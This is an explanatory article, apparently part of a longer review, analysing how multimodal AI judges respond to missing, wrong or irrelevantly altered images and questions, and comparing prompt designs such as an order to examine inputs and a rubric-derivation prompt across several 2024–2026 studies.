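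When Lee and colleagues excluded the abstentions, the overall scores fell from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic. They take these modest changes as support for the original method. But excluding abstentions removes the cases in which the judge detected the problem, so a judge gets no credit for abstaining. If each abstention on the first five tests counted as a full drop in score, the overall scores would be about 0.74 for GPT-5 mini, 0.79 for Qwen and 0.64 for LLaVA-Critic. This assumption is generous to the judges, but it moves GPT-5 mini from last place to well ahead of LLaVA-Critic.

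Whether a forced score is fair depends on which inputs are missing. If only the response is left, a judge that writes "N/A" has done better than one that guesses. If the question is intact but the picture is black, a high score is hard to defend because it implies that the response is correct, which the judge couldn't know. A very low score is also a problem when developers use the judge for training. If a pipeline loses the image and the judge gives a correct response a 1, the model is penalised for a fault in the data. If the judge abstains, the developer can discard the item.

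### Edits that the judge may not notice

A black picture is such an extreme change that a judge can react to it without checking any detail. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines a finer test that changes one fact in the image.

The judge reads a worked solution with one false visual claim, for instance that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is another colour. The test then edits the picture so that the claim becomes true, and leaves the text alone. A judge that relies on the picture should change its verdict. As a control, the judge also sees the original picture saved again with its content intact, which shouldn't change anything. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates:

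VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after the harmless re-encoding

VGS is 0 for a judge that never uses the picture and 1 for a judge that always follows it. Across nine judges and four datasets, 41.0% of verdicts changed after the edit and 3.8% after the re-encoding. Subtracting the second rate from the first controls for noise, which BD does not do. VGS doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that read every picture correctly and always gave the opposite verdict would also score 1.

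A low sensitivity score is hard to interpret because a verdict can respond to an edit only if the edit changes how the judge interprets the picture. For example, if an edit changes a colour but the new colour is hard to make out, a judge that uses the picture will keep the same verdict, as will one that ignores it. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. Their definition also covers a judge that detects the new colour but overrides it with prior expectations.

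To separate the two kinds of judge, they use a second test on the original picture. The judge scores the correct solution and the one with the false claim, and the test records how often it prefers the correct one. The texts are equally fluent, so a judge that can't see the picture should do so at most half the time. This detection rate estimates how often the judge can read the relevant detail before the edit, and the first test estimates how often it can do so afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of edits it missed:

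missed edits = detection rate − VGS − share of verdicts changed by re-encoding

For example, GPT-4o detected the false claim in 58% of cases on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Its verdict changed after 35% of the edits and 8% of the re-encodings, which gives a VGS of 0.27. The share of missed edits is 0.58 − 0.27 − 0.08, or 0.23.

| Judge (average of four datasets) | VGS | Detection rate | Missed edits |
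|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The detection rate was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. On the two larger datasets, with 100 and 104 items, it was always higher, by 0.32 on average. On those two datasets, the typical judge responded to only 54% of the edits whose original detail it could read. Khanbayov and Kurban had noticed this pattern before they worked out the theory behind it, so they recorded a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before running it. The prediction held on all four datasets.

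They also count six false alarms, where a VGS below 0.20 is a sign that the judge ignores the picture but a detection rate above 0.5 shows that it uses it. Only two are convincing, because the detection rates in the other four were between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to 0.5 to distinguish clearly with samples of this size. When they ran judges without any picture, one reached 0.64 on one of the small datasets.

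One of the two stronger cases has an explanation unrelated to visual perception. Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim in all 22 items about state capitals on a map but had a VGS of zero. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold that turned them into verdicts. The fall is also odd, because an edit that makes a claim true should raise the score. BD and BC use the scores directly and would have reflected the change.

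Counting only exact matches, by contrast, can make small shifts look serious. When Dev and colleagues paraphrased student essays graded from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score only 40% of the time. But across the whole essay benchmark, its scores were off by an average of 0.34 points.

The mathematics behind the missed-edit figure is sound if its assumptions hold, but the evidence that judges fail to see the edits is weaker. If visibility were the problem, larger edits should change more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of the change to a bar in a chart and found no such increase for three of four judges, and almost no change for the fourth. The formula also assumes that a judge that misreads the original picture doesn't misread it as showing the false value. That assumption fails when only two values are possible, as in two of the four datasets. Khanbayov and Kurban's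 advice to report the detection rate next to VGS, and not to reject a judge on a low VGS alone, still holds.

In their tests, the four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the picture was blank but in only 57% when it came from another item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the widest gap, at 90% and 33%. It had shown the reverse in Lee and colleagues' tests, where its BD with reasoning was 0.556 for a black image and 0.905 for a wrong one. The choice of wrong picture may explain the difference, since elephants in place of a financial report are easier to notice than one map of the United States in place of another. A strong reaction to a blank or absurd picture therefore doesn't show that a judge checks details.

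### Testing both kinds of change on the same case

GridWM-Judge, the grid-world test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, is based on the principle that a verdict should change when the outcome changes and stay the same when only the presentation changes. A simulator generates every run, so the correct verdict is known exactly.

To make a change that matters, the team might move the goal before the run starts and replay the same actions, so that the agent still picks up the key and opens the door but no longer reaches the goal. To make changes that don't matter, they reverse the display order of the frames, add visual noise, adjust the colours, or open the prompt with a remark that the run may have succeeded or failed.

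Three rates summarise the response to changes that matter:

- Activation is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts.
- Raw discrimination is the share of pairs in which it accepts the success and also rejects the matching failure.
- Conditional discrimination is raw discrimination divided by activation, so it covers only pairs in which the judge accepted the success.

Conditional discrimination is easy to misread when a judge accepts few successful runs. GPT-5.4 accepted one of 18 and rejected the matching failure, so its score of 100% is based on a single pair. Zhang and colleagues don't treat the figure as evidence when a judge has accepted fewer than ten successes. They also flag any judge that accepts under 10% of successes, or over 90% of both successes and failures. Either kind of judge could get an excellent BC. Qwen3-32B was in the second group when it was given each run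 as a single storyboard. It accepted every success and every matching failure, so its raw discrimination was zero.

GPT-5.4's near-total rejection depended on the format of the test. When the judge first saw a successful run as an example and then decided whether a second run achieved the same goal, GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of successes and rejected 50% of failures. On a larger set of 432 pairs, its raw discrimination was 0.322, only a little better than the 0.25 expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.088, which is worse than chance, because it rejected most of the successful runs as well as most of the failed ones.

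Changes in average accuracy understated how often presentation affected whether verdicts were correct. Across ten judges, reversing the frames changed whether the verdict was correct in 21.1% of 1,080 comparisons, but accuracy fell by only 4.1 percentage points because many errors became correct verdicts. Adding visual noise changed whether the verdict was correct in 12.4% of comparisons and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. None of the 180 separate comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so these figures don't show that any particular judge is sensitive to any particular change.

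The team also checked how much of the failure came from reading the images. They gave two judges a written account of observable facts from each run, leaving out the goal and the outcome. On the same 98 pairs, raw discrimination rose from 0.469 with images to 0.765 with text for GPT-5.4, and from 0.602 to 0.929 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that much of the judges' weakness was in extracting facts from the images.

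## Ordering the judge to examine the instruction, the image and the response

The simplest remedy for a judge that neglects the image is to order it to look at the image. Lee and colleagues did this by adding about 50 words to their plain prompt. They then reran three judges on the MM-JudgeBias samples with this constraints prompt, which they call "modality constraints".

### What the prompt adds

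The opening, the scoring scale and the output format are the same as in the plain prompt. The difference lies in the first two directions, here in paraphrase:

1. Before writing any feedback, carefully examine all the inputs: the image, if there is one, the instruction and the response. Do not skip or neglect any of them. Ground the evaluation in every available kind of input.
2. Write detailed feedback on the response, judging it strictly by how well it follows the instruction, and take the image into account when it is relevant.

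Only the first direction and the end of the second are new. The prompt still doesn't specify how the judge should carry out the order. The judge doesn't have to write down what it saw, so a reader can't tell from the feedback whether it examined the image. The prompt also sets no penalty for a black or unrelated image.

The order to examine the image is qualified by "if any" and "when relevant", so a careless judge can still ignore the image. Under the constraints prompt, the judge in the elephant case could again fail to penalize the wrong picture, because the standard is still how well the response follows the instruction.

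### Two judges improved and one got worse

The overall scores below are averages over the nine tests. The middle column gives the scores for the score guide, which adds a description of each score level to the plain prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Score guide | Constraints prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 |

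GPT-5 mini's results show where its gain came from:

| Change to the input | Plain prompt | Constraints prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Black image (BD) | 0.111 | 0.225 |
| No question (BD) | 0.222 | 0.208 |
| Black image and no question (BD) | 0.337 | 0.414 |
| Wrong question (BD) | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Wrong image (BD) | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| Four robustness tests (average BC) | 0.916 | 0.913 |

All of the gain came from the three tests in which the picture is missing or wrong. The equally explicit order to examine the instruction had no effect on the test in which the question is missing, perhaps because the judge can often infer the question from the response.

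GPT-5 mini's improvement on images looks real. A noisier or stricter judge would also have a higher BD, but its BC would normally fall, and GPT-5 mini's BC hardly changed. The rises also seem much larger than ordinary variation, judging by the paper's two sets of plain-prompt results for this judge, which differ by at most 0.014 on any test.

The improvement is still small in practice. With a black image, a response that first scored 10 would drop to about 9 under the plain prompt and about 8 under the constraints prompt. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the same response would drop to about 1.8 under the plain prompt. A developer whose pipeline sometimes loses images would gain far more from changing the judge than from adding this order to the prompt.

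Qwen's gain is harder to break down by test because two of the paper's tables give different starting scores. One gives a BD of 0.210 for a missing question and 0.529 for a wrong image, and the other gives 0.541 and 0.214. The second table probably has the two values swapped, since Qwen scored 0.225 and 0.567 on these tests with the score guide. The overall score is the same either way.

If the first table is right, Qwen followed the same pattern as GPT-5 mini. Its BD rose from 0.529 to 0.635 when the image was wrong and from about 0.18 to about 0.32 when the image was black, but fell from 0.210 to 0.174 when the question was missing.

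### Prompt length and wording

Any change to a prompt can shift a judge's scores, so the gains might have come from the extra text rather than the order to examine the inputs. The score guide is a useful control because it adds about 180 words to the plain prompt, more than three times as many as the constraints prompt adds, without mentioning the image.

Length explains little for GPT-5 mini. The score guide barely changed its overall score and raised its BD for a wrong image only from 0.183 to 0.197. Its BD for a black image rose somewhat more, from 0.111 to 0.145, but that is less than a third of the rise under the constraints prompt.

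The case is weaker for Qwen, where the score guide alone produced 0.014 of the 0.034 gain. When both the question and the image were missing, the guide raised Qwen's BD from 0.410 to 0.608, slightly above the 0.590 it reached with the constraints prompt. This may be because the guide reserves the lowest score for responses that fail to address the instruction at all, which is a natural description of a response with no instruction.

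The score guide doesn't control for emphasis. The constraints prompt puts words such as "MUST" and "ALL" in capitals, and a stern tone might make a judge more careful regardless of what it is told to examine. A closer control would use the same tone but tell the judge to examine something unrelated to the image, such as the response's spelling. Lee and colleagues also tried only one wording of each prompt, so the effect of rephrasing them is unknown.

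### Why LLaVA-Critic may have got worse

LLaVA-Critic-7B, the only one of the three that was trained specifically to judge, did worse with the constraints prompt in every group of tests.

| Group of tests | Plain prompt | Score guide | Constraints prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs (BD) | 0.308 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| Wrong inputs (BD) | 0.705 | 0.673 | 0.666 |
| Irrelevant changes (BC) | 0.872 | 0.894 | 0.832 |

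On missing and wrong inputs, the judge lost almost as much with the score guide as with the constraints prompt, so the order to examine the instruction, the image and the response probably did not cause those losses.

One conjecture is that training on a fixed judging format left the model poorly prepared for new instructions. Its developers trained it on LLaVA-Critic-113k, a dedicated collection of judging examples, and it may have learned to produce a certain kind of verdict whenever a prompt resembles those examples. Its results are consistent with this, since it chose "N/A" far less often than the other two judges when both the question and the image were missing.

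But unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, because the rubric-derivation prompt differs even more from the plain one, and it raised LLaVA-Critic's overall score slightly, to 0.653.

The difference may instead lie in how the models work. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reason at length before they answer, so they can examine the inputs first when told to. LLaVA-Critic begins its feedback straight away, so it may need a prompt that spells out the steps. Results from one specialised judge can't separate these explanations. A simple first test would be to reword the plain prompt without changing its meaning and see whether LLaVA-Critic's scores fall again.

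The loss of stability is a separate problem, because the score guide made LLaVA-Critic slightly more stable. Under the constraints prompt, BC fell from 0.869 to 0.792 when the image's appearance changed and from 0.864 to 0.808 when text was added below the image. It barely changed, from 0.824 to 0.821, when a written description was added to the question. The order to examine the image may have made this judge respond more to the image's appearance, but not to its content.

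### The three-step prompt of 2024

Prompts have told multimodal judges to examine the image since such judging began. In 2024, the ordinary prompts that Chen and colleagues used for scoring and pairwise comparison already told the judge to examine the image attentively, and most of their judges also had to analyse the responses before giving a verdict. Human annotators still found hallucinations in these analyses, meaning details that didn't match reality or that the judge had made up.

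Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V and Gemini complete three more steps before the usual analysis. Each judge examined the image and instruction together, then the image, then the instruction. During these steps, it explained how it understood the image and gave its own response to the instruction.

Hallucinations fell by 33–49% in scoring, 28–36% in pairwise comparison and 36–44% in ranking, depending on the kind of material involved. Agreement with human raters did not improve:

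| Measure (average of ten datasets) | GPT-4V, ordinary | GPT-4V, three steps | Gemini, ordinary | Gemini, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.557 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.144 |
| Pairwise accuracy without ties | 0.806 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.377 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 0.683 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.291 |
| Distance from human ranking (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.419 | 0.400 | 0.509 |

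GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell on all ten datasets. On one collection of captioned web images, it went from 0.431 to 0.038.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to early errors carrying forward. If the judge misreads the picture in an early step, it bases its own answer on the misreading and then measures the response against that answer. In the shirt example, a judge that first writes that the tag reads L will mark down the correct answer, M. With the ordinary prompt, it might never have committed to a size. The extra steps can thus do harm even when they reduce the number of hallucinations, because each remaining one has more influence on the verdict.

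This account is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it directly. Doing so would require comparing the judge's verdicts after correct and incorrect early steps, or correcting a misreading by hand and letting the judge continue.

The reduction in hallucinations is also less certain than it looks. The team measured the reduction on difficult cases it had selected partly because the judges had hallucinated on them. Some of those hallucinations would probably have disappeared if the team had run the ordinary prompt again. The set was also small. All nine published percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 39, which suggests that the set had 39 cases.

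Gemini's results have a further problem. Chen and colleagues also ran a later version of Gemini with the ordinary prompt. On the same ten datasets, its correlation averaged 0.141 and its pairwise accuracy without ties averaged 0.337, close to the three-step results of 0.144 and 0.377. The three-step results also include AI-generated pictures. The team left these out for the original Gemini, which had trouble processing them, but included them for the later version.

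If the three-step test used the later version, most of Gemini's apparent collapse came from the change of model. GPT-4V's results are therefore better evidence that the extra steps did harm.

Looking more carefully at the image would have helped a judge little on this benchmark. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that GPT-4o chose the human-preferred answer in 66.5% of the benchmark's pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. In about two thirds of the pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, which a judge can often identify from the text alone. This helps explain why agreement didn't rise, but it doesn't explain why agreement fell so far.

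The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured how judges react to altered inputs, while Chen and colleagues measured agreement with people. GPT-5 mini became more sensitive to missing and wrong pictures under the constraints prompt, but this doesn't show that its ordinary scores moved closer to human ones. The constraints prompt carries less risk of the error Chen and colleagues describe, because it doesn't make the judge commit in writing to a reading of the picture before it considers the response.

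### Newer evidence on telling a model to look

Prompts that tell the judge to examine the image first remain in use despite the 2024 result. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of uncertainty in multimodal judging, tells its judges to examine the image, analyse it thoroughly and use that analysis to criticise the response before giving a verdict. It uses the same prompt for every judge on the 2024 benchmark, so its results can't show whether examining the image first helps.

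A small test in *MER-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on changing the emotional message of memes, compared four versions of a judge prompt on 100 outputs. The versions varied whether the image came before or after the task text, and whether the judge gave its reasons before or after its scores. Agreement with experts was highest when the image came first and the reasons preceded the scores. This supports putting the image early, but all four versions supplied the same material, and the test did not compare prompts with and without an order to examine it.

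The clearest evidence that such an order can work comes from a study of question answering rather than judging. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about an image, then secretly replaced the image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. They built 800 such pairs, mostly from mathematics and exam questions. In one condition, they added a remark to the model's own reasoning that it should check the image again. In the other, they gave that instruction in a new user message.

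Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given only the second image. After the remark in its own reasoning, it got 34.1% right, mostly because it continued as if the first image were still there. After the user's message, it got 85.4% right. Shi and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. The user's message increased attention to the image much more than the model's own remark did.

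This supports using orders like the one in the constraints prompt, which also come from the user. It is another reason not to trust a judge's written claim that it has checked the image. Long reasoning made the problem worse. After the swap, the standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 17.9 percentage points and the reasoning version lost 48.3.

However, the order in the constraints prompt comes before the judge has written anything, whereas the user's message in the swap test came after the model had reached an answer. The equivalent for a judge would be to let it draft its feedback and then tell it, in a second message, to check the draft against the image. Khanbayov and Kurban list an explicit instruction to look at the image as one of the conditions they have yet to run on their judges.

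## Having the judge derive a rubric from the instruction

The constraints prompt requires a judge to look at the image but doesn't specify what to look for. With a more demanding prompt from Lee and colleagues, called "modality reasoning", the judge turns the instruction into a list of things the response has to get right, then checks them one by one. All three judges got their highest overall score with this prompt, but their scoring also became less stable under changes that shouldn't affect a score.

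### Three steps before the score

The prompt opens with the same sentence as the plain one and then sets out three steps in about 170 words, here in paraphrase:

1. Break the instruction into small, separate items that you can score one at a time. Include every explicit and implicit requirement, and decide whether each one depends on the image, the response or both.
2. Examine the image and the response, and identify where the response meets, partly meets or fails the requirements. Penalise omissions, broken constraints, made-up details and wrong or missing use of the image.
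3. Combine the results into one assessment, write feedback based on the rubric, and give a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The simpler prompts have no equivalent of the first step. Once the judge has noted that an item depends on the image, it can recognize that a black or unrelated picture leaves that item unsupported. In the elephant case, the judge noticed that the picture was wrong but did not treat this as important. An item such as "the two amounts match the note on the page" would have given it a reason to.

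The prompt has no rule for rubric items that the judge can't check, and no formula or weights for turning items into a score. It also doesn't require the judge to print the rubric, because the output consists of feedback and a score. A judge with built-in reasoning can draw up the rubric while it reasons, but LLaVA-Critic-7B starts on its feedback immediately, so it has to put any rubric there.

The judge receives the response in the same message as the instruction, so it can shape the rubric items around what the response contains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tests a text-only procedure that prevents this. In a first call, the judge reads only the user's prompt and writes four to seven questions that it can check independently. In a second call, it uses the questions to choose between two responses.

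### One chart question with three pictures

In an invented example, a bar chart shows that a shop sold 20 bicycles in January, 35 in February, 50 in March and 40 in April. The instruction is to state in one sentence which month had the highest sales and how many more bicycles the shop sold that month than in January. The response is that March was highest with 50 bicycles, 30 more than the 20 sold in January.

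A careful judge might derive four items and reach these verdicts with the right chart, with a black image, and with a photograph of a harbour:

| Item | Depends on the image | Right chart | Black image | Harbour photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the month with the tallest bar | Yes | Met | Can't check | Not met, no bars |
| Gives the right sales for both months | Yes | Met | Can't check | Not met, no bars |
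| Subtracts correctly | No | Met | Met | Met |
| Answers in one sentence | No | Met | Met | Met |

The response earns a 10 with the right chart but meets only two of the four items with the harbour photograph. If the judge scores by the share of items met, the second score is 1 + 9 × 2/4 = 5.5, which the judge has to round to 5 or 6. The BD is then about 0.5, even though the judge has made no mistake. To reach a BD of 1, the judge would have to treat the image-dependent items as essential and give the lowest score when the response fails them.

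With the black image, the judge must also choose how to score unchecked items. A judge that counts them as failed also gives 5.5, while one that counts them as passed still gives 10, for a BD of 0. The same four verdicts can therefore produce very different scores, depending on a rule that the prompt leaves out.

Scoring by items can also give too high a score to a response that answers a different question. Suppose the bicycle response is paired with a question that asks for one sentence on what a shop sign says. The judge might derive two items, one for the wording of the sign and one for the length of the answer. The response fails the item about the sign but is one sentence long, so scoring by share again gives 5.5. A judge scoring holistically would probably give it a 1.

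All this assumes a good rubric. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of rubric writing for text, models without example rubrics tend to write sensible but generic and under-specified criteria. For the bicycle chart, a generic rubric might consist of "accurate", "clear" and "complete". "Accurate" doesn't specify that two numbers have to come from the chart, so a judge could tick it after checking only the subtraction.

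### Large gains on pictures, losses elsewhere

Overall scores rose from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. The separate tests moved much more than these totals, and in both directions:

| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini, plain | GPT-5 mini, rubric | LLaVA-Critic, plain | LLaVA-Critic, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
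| Black image (BD) | 0.111 | 0.372 | 0.238 | 0.453 |
| No question (BD) | 0.222 | 0.186 | 0.266 | 0.301 |
| Black image and no question (BD) | 0.337 | 0.438 | 0.420 | 0.630 |
| Wrong question (BD) | 0.995 | 0.852 | 0.958 | 0.946 |
| Wrong image (BD) | 0.183 | 0.399 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| Four robustness tests (average BC) | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.744 |

The figure of 0.744 follows from LLaVA-Critic's overall score and its five BD values.

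When GPT-5 mini derived a rubric from the instruction, a black image lowered its scores by more than three times as much. A response that first scored 10 would drop to about 6.7, compared with 9 under the plain prompt. With a wrong image, it would drop to about 6.4 instead of 8.4. These are real improvements, but the judge still gives a fairly good score to a response it cannot verify.

The drop on the wrong-question test is surprising because nearly every judge passes that test with the plain prompt. GPT-5 mini would now give a response to the wrong question about 2.3 on average, up from 1. Partial credit for incidental items, as in the shop-sign example, would produce this increase, but so would failing completely in one case out of seven and scoring the rest correctly. The averages don't show which happened. LLaVA-Critic's result hardly changed, so deriving a rubric doesn't always lead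 to this error.

The rubric-derivation prompt barely improved GPT-5 mini's score over the constraints prompt, which had already brought it to 0.644. In total, the model gained 0.255 on the three tests with a missing or wrong picture, but lost 0.151 on the two tests that alter only the question and 0.097 on the four robustness tests, for a net gain of 0.007 across all nine. A developer whose pipeline sometimes loses or mixes up images may still prefer the rubric-derivation prompt. If the images always arrive intact, there is no reason in these results to choose it for GPT-5 mini.

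Another drawback is the extra compute, because a judge that works through a rubric writes more. The 2026 rubric survey by Chen and colleagues cites work on text in which rubric guidance improved results only marginally while using more than eight times the compute.

LLaVA-Critic's overall gain depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. It gains only 0.006 overall because it reacts much more strongly to bad inputs but is also much less stable. If missing inputs, wrong inputs and irrelevant changes each counted for a third, its score would rise from 0.628 to 0.655.

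Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each test has about 200 cases, each with a value between 0 and 1. By a rough worst-case calculation, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is up to 0.05 on a single test and up to 0.017 on the overall score. GPT-5 mini's gains on black and wrong images are far larger than these standard errors, but its loss on missing questions and LLaVA-Critic's overall gain are not far larger.

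### Two exchanged figures for Qwen

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the largest overall gain, but its plain-prompt scores for a missing question and a wrong image are probably swapped in the comparison of prompts.

Swapping the two values brings all nine plain-prompt results within 0.012 of the paper's main results. Lee and colleagues' leaderboard on the project website also matches the main results, though it probably uses the same data.

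The correction changes which problem the rubric-derivation prompt seems to solve:

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Plain, as printed | Plain, corrected | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question (BD) | 0.541 | 0.214 | 0.451 |
| Wrong image (BD) | 0.214 | 0.541 | 0.628 |

In the printed figures, the judge became less responsive to a missing question and nearly three times as responsive to a wrong image. In the corrected figures, its response to a missing question more than doubled, and its response to a wrong image rose modestly. The correction also changes the published group averages for the plain prompt, from 0.377 to 0.268 for missing inputs and from 0.604 to 0.767 for wrong inputs.

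A comparison with the constraints prompt doesn't depend on the disputed values, and it supports the same conclusion. Under that prompt, Qwen scored 0.174 for a missing question and 0.635 for a wrong image. The rubric-derivation prompt added 0.277 on the missing question and nothing on the wrong image. Qwen's total gain over the constraints prompt across the nine tests is about 0.29, so nearly all of it comes from the missing-question test.

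It makes sense that a judge told to break down the instruction first would notice when it is blank. But GPT-5 mini was told to do the same and reacted slightly less to a blank instruction than before. It may have reconstructed the question from the response and derived its rubric from that, in which case the response would usually satisfy the rubric.

### Noise can't explain the gains

Lee and colleagues call the loss of stability a trade-off and conclude that the problem needs a more carefully designed solution, but they don't test what caused the loss.

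The simplest possible explanation for the gains in sensitivity is random variation, since a noisier judge has a lower BC and a higher BD. If the rubric-derivation prompt only made the judges noisier, the gains would not be real.

The gains in BD are too large to be explained by noise, at least for GPT-5 mini. When the original score is 5.5 or higher, BD and BC divide by the same number, y − 1. Random changes in either direction lower BC, but only downward changes raise BD, so symmetric noise raises BD by at most about half as much as it lowers BC. GPT-5 mini's average BC fell by 0.027, so noise could have added about 0.014 to its BD, which actually rose by 0.261 for a black image and 0.216 for a wrong one.

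LLaVA-Critic lost 0.128 in BC, so noise could account for as much as 0.064 of a gain. That would explain all of its 0.035 gain on missing questions and about half of its 0.120 gain on wrong images, but only a minority of its 0.215 and 0.210 gains on the two tests with a black image.

The limit doesn't hold for low original scores. From a score of 3, a random move of one point up or down lowers BC by 0.143 and raises BD by 0.25. The argument would therefore be weaker if the rubric-derivation prompt had made a judge give many scores below 5.5.

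### A stricter judge

The prompt's wording invites strictness. It demands an exhaustive breakdown, includes implicit requirements, warns against overlooking minor details and lists several faults to penalise.

In work on text, the content of the checks mattered far more than a stern tone. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade security reports on made-up cloud-computing systems. A report passed only if it met every check. About 96% of the correct reports passed with six hand-written checks, but only about 4% passed with twelve checks written by a model. The judge caught every flawed report with either rubric. Changing the judge model, or rewriting the same checks as a paragraph, changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

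Nearly all the model-written checks that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A judge looking for implicit requirements in the bicycle question could similarly decide that the response should mention the chart's title or comment on the trend. The effect would be milder on a ten-point scale, where one unmet item may lower the score by a point or two instead of failing the response. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed check in another model-written rubric, the pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

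Strictness affects BC because the same shift in points counts for more when the original score is lower. GPT-5 mini's average loss from a perfect BC of 1 grew by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.111. If its typical original score fell from 9 to 7, the same point shifts would produce about that increase. Strictness could therefore account for all of its lost stability.

A change in the original scores alone can't explain why LLaVA-Critic's loss doubled from 0.128 to 0.256. With whole-number scores, the denominator of BC is always between 5 and 9, so such a change can multiply the loss by at most 1.8. This judge's scores must have moved by more points than before.

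Strictness also doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini reacted so much more to a black image. If the typical original score were 7 instead of 9 and the drop in points stayed the same, its BD would rise from 0.111 to about 0.148. For the same drop to produce a BD of 0.372, the typical original score would have to be about 3.4.

### Mirrored and rotated pictures

Another possibility is that the judges improved and scored lower on the robustness test as a result, since altering an image, for example by mirroring it, can change the right answer.

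Such changes are common in that test. For each image, the software chooses one of four geometric changes: a half-turn, a mirror image, a flip, or a rotation of up to seven degrees. If each is equally likely, about 146 of the test's 195 images end up reversed or upside down.

Many questions have the same answer after the image is mirrored or rotated. In a mirrored version of the bicycle chart, the tallest bar still belongs to March, because the label moves with the bar. But Lee and colleagues also publish a question from a different test about how many organisms in a food web meet certain conditions and are "located on the right half of the diagram." Mirroring the diagram could change that number. In the slope question described earlier, a half-turn leaves the slope of every line unchanged but changes which corner is furthest right, so the question may then refer to a different line.

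Reversed text is also a problem, because a judge that can no longer read a scanned form has good reason to lower the score it gives, even though the correct answer to the question hasn't changed. The software also adjusts colours and their temperature, which could affect questions about shades. A fairer test would leave out mirroring, flips and half-turns for any question that involves direction, position or printed text.

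Yet these flaws explain little of the loss, because GPT-5 mini lost less on this test than on any other robustness test:

| Irrelevant change | Plain prompt (BC) | Rubric-derivation prompt (BC) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered in appearance | 0.872 | 0.864 | −0.008 |
| Description added | 0.900 | 0.876 | −0.024 |
| Unneeded image added | 0.961 | 0.932 | −0.029 |
| Text printed below the image | 0.931 | 0.885 | −0.046 |

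Qwen's BC also fell less when the image's appearance changed (from 0.877 to 0.839) than when a description followed the question (from 0.889 to 0.815). If the judges had lost points for correctly noticing mirrored pictures, the altered images should have produced the largest losses.

### A new rubric for every score

The prompt makes the judge write a new rubric each time, so the original and altered versions of a case can get different rubrics. Suppose a response meets three of four items. Scored by the share of items met, it gets 7.75, which rounds to 8. If the next rubric splits the failed item into two, the response meets three of five and gets 6.4, which rounds to 6. The BC for this case is 0.714, even though the judge found the same fault both times.

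Researchers who use rubrics to grade computer code face the same problem, since two rubrics written separately for the same task may cover different requirements. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write a rubric for each programming task and a separate judge apply it.

Gerek and colleagues therefore treat raw scores as comparable only when they come from the same rubric. Under the rubric-derivation prompt, BD and BC compare scores from two different rubrics.

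A judge working from a fixed rubric gives fairly consistent verdicts on individual items. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged each of 200 rubric items five times. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. These items concern code, and a judge may be less consistent when it has to interpret an image.

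The altered inputs can also change the rubric in a predictable way. In the description test, the added text becomes part of the question, where the judge is instructed to find every requirement. The description of the patterned travel bag mentions metal rings, diamond shapes and a flat, rectangular form. A judge that turns these details into rubric items will grade the response by a different standard. When the description is of a different picture, as with the bald man in the café, the new items may contradict the image.

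An unneeded picture could cause a similar problem. The rule about penalising responses that don't use the image applies only "when relevant", but a judge might still decide that a fantasy story should have drawn on the photograph beside it. A judge could also mistake text printed below an image for a further requirement.

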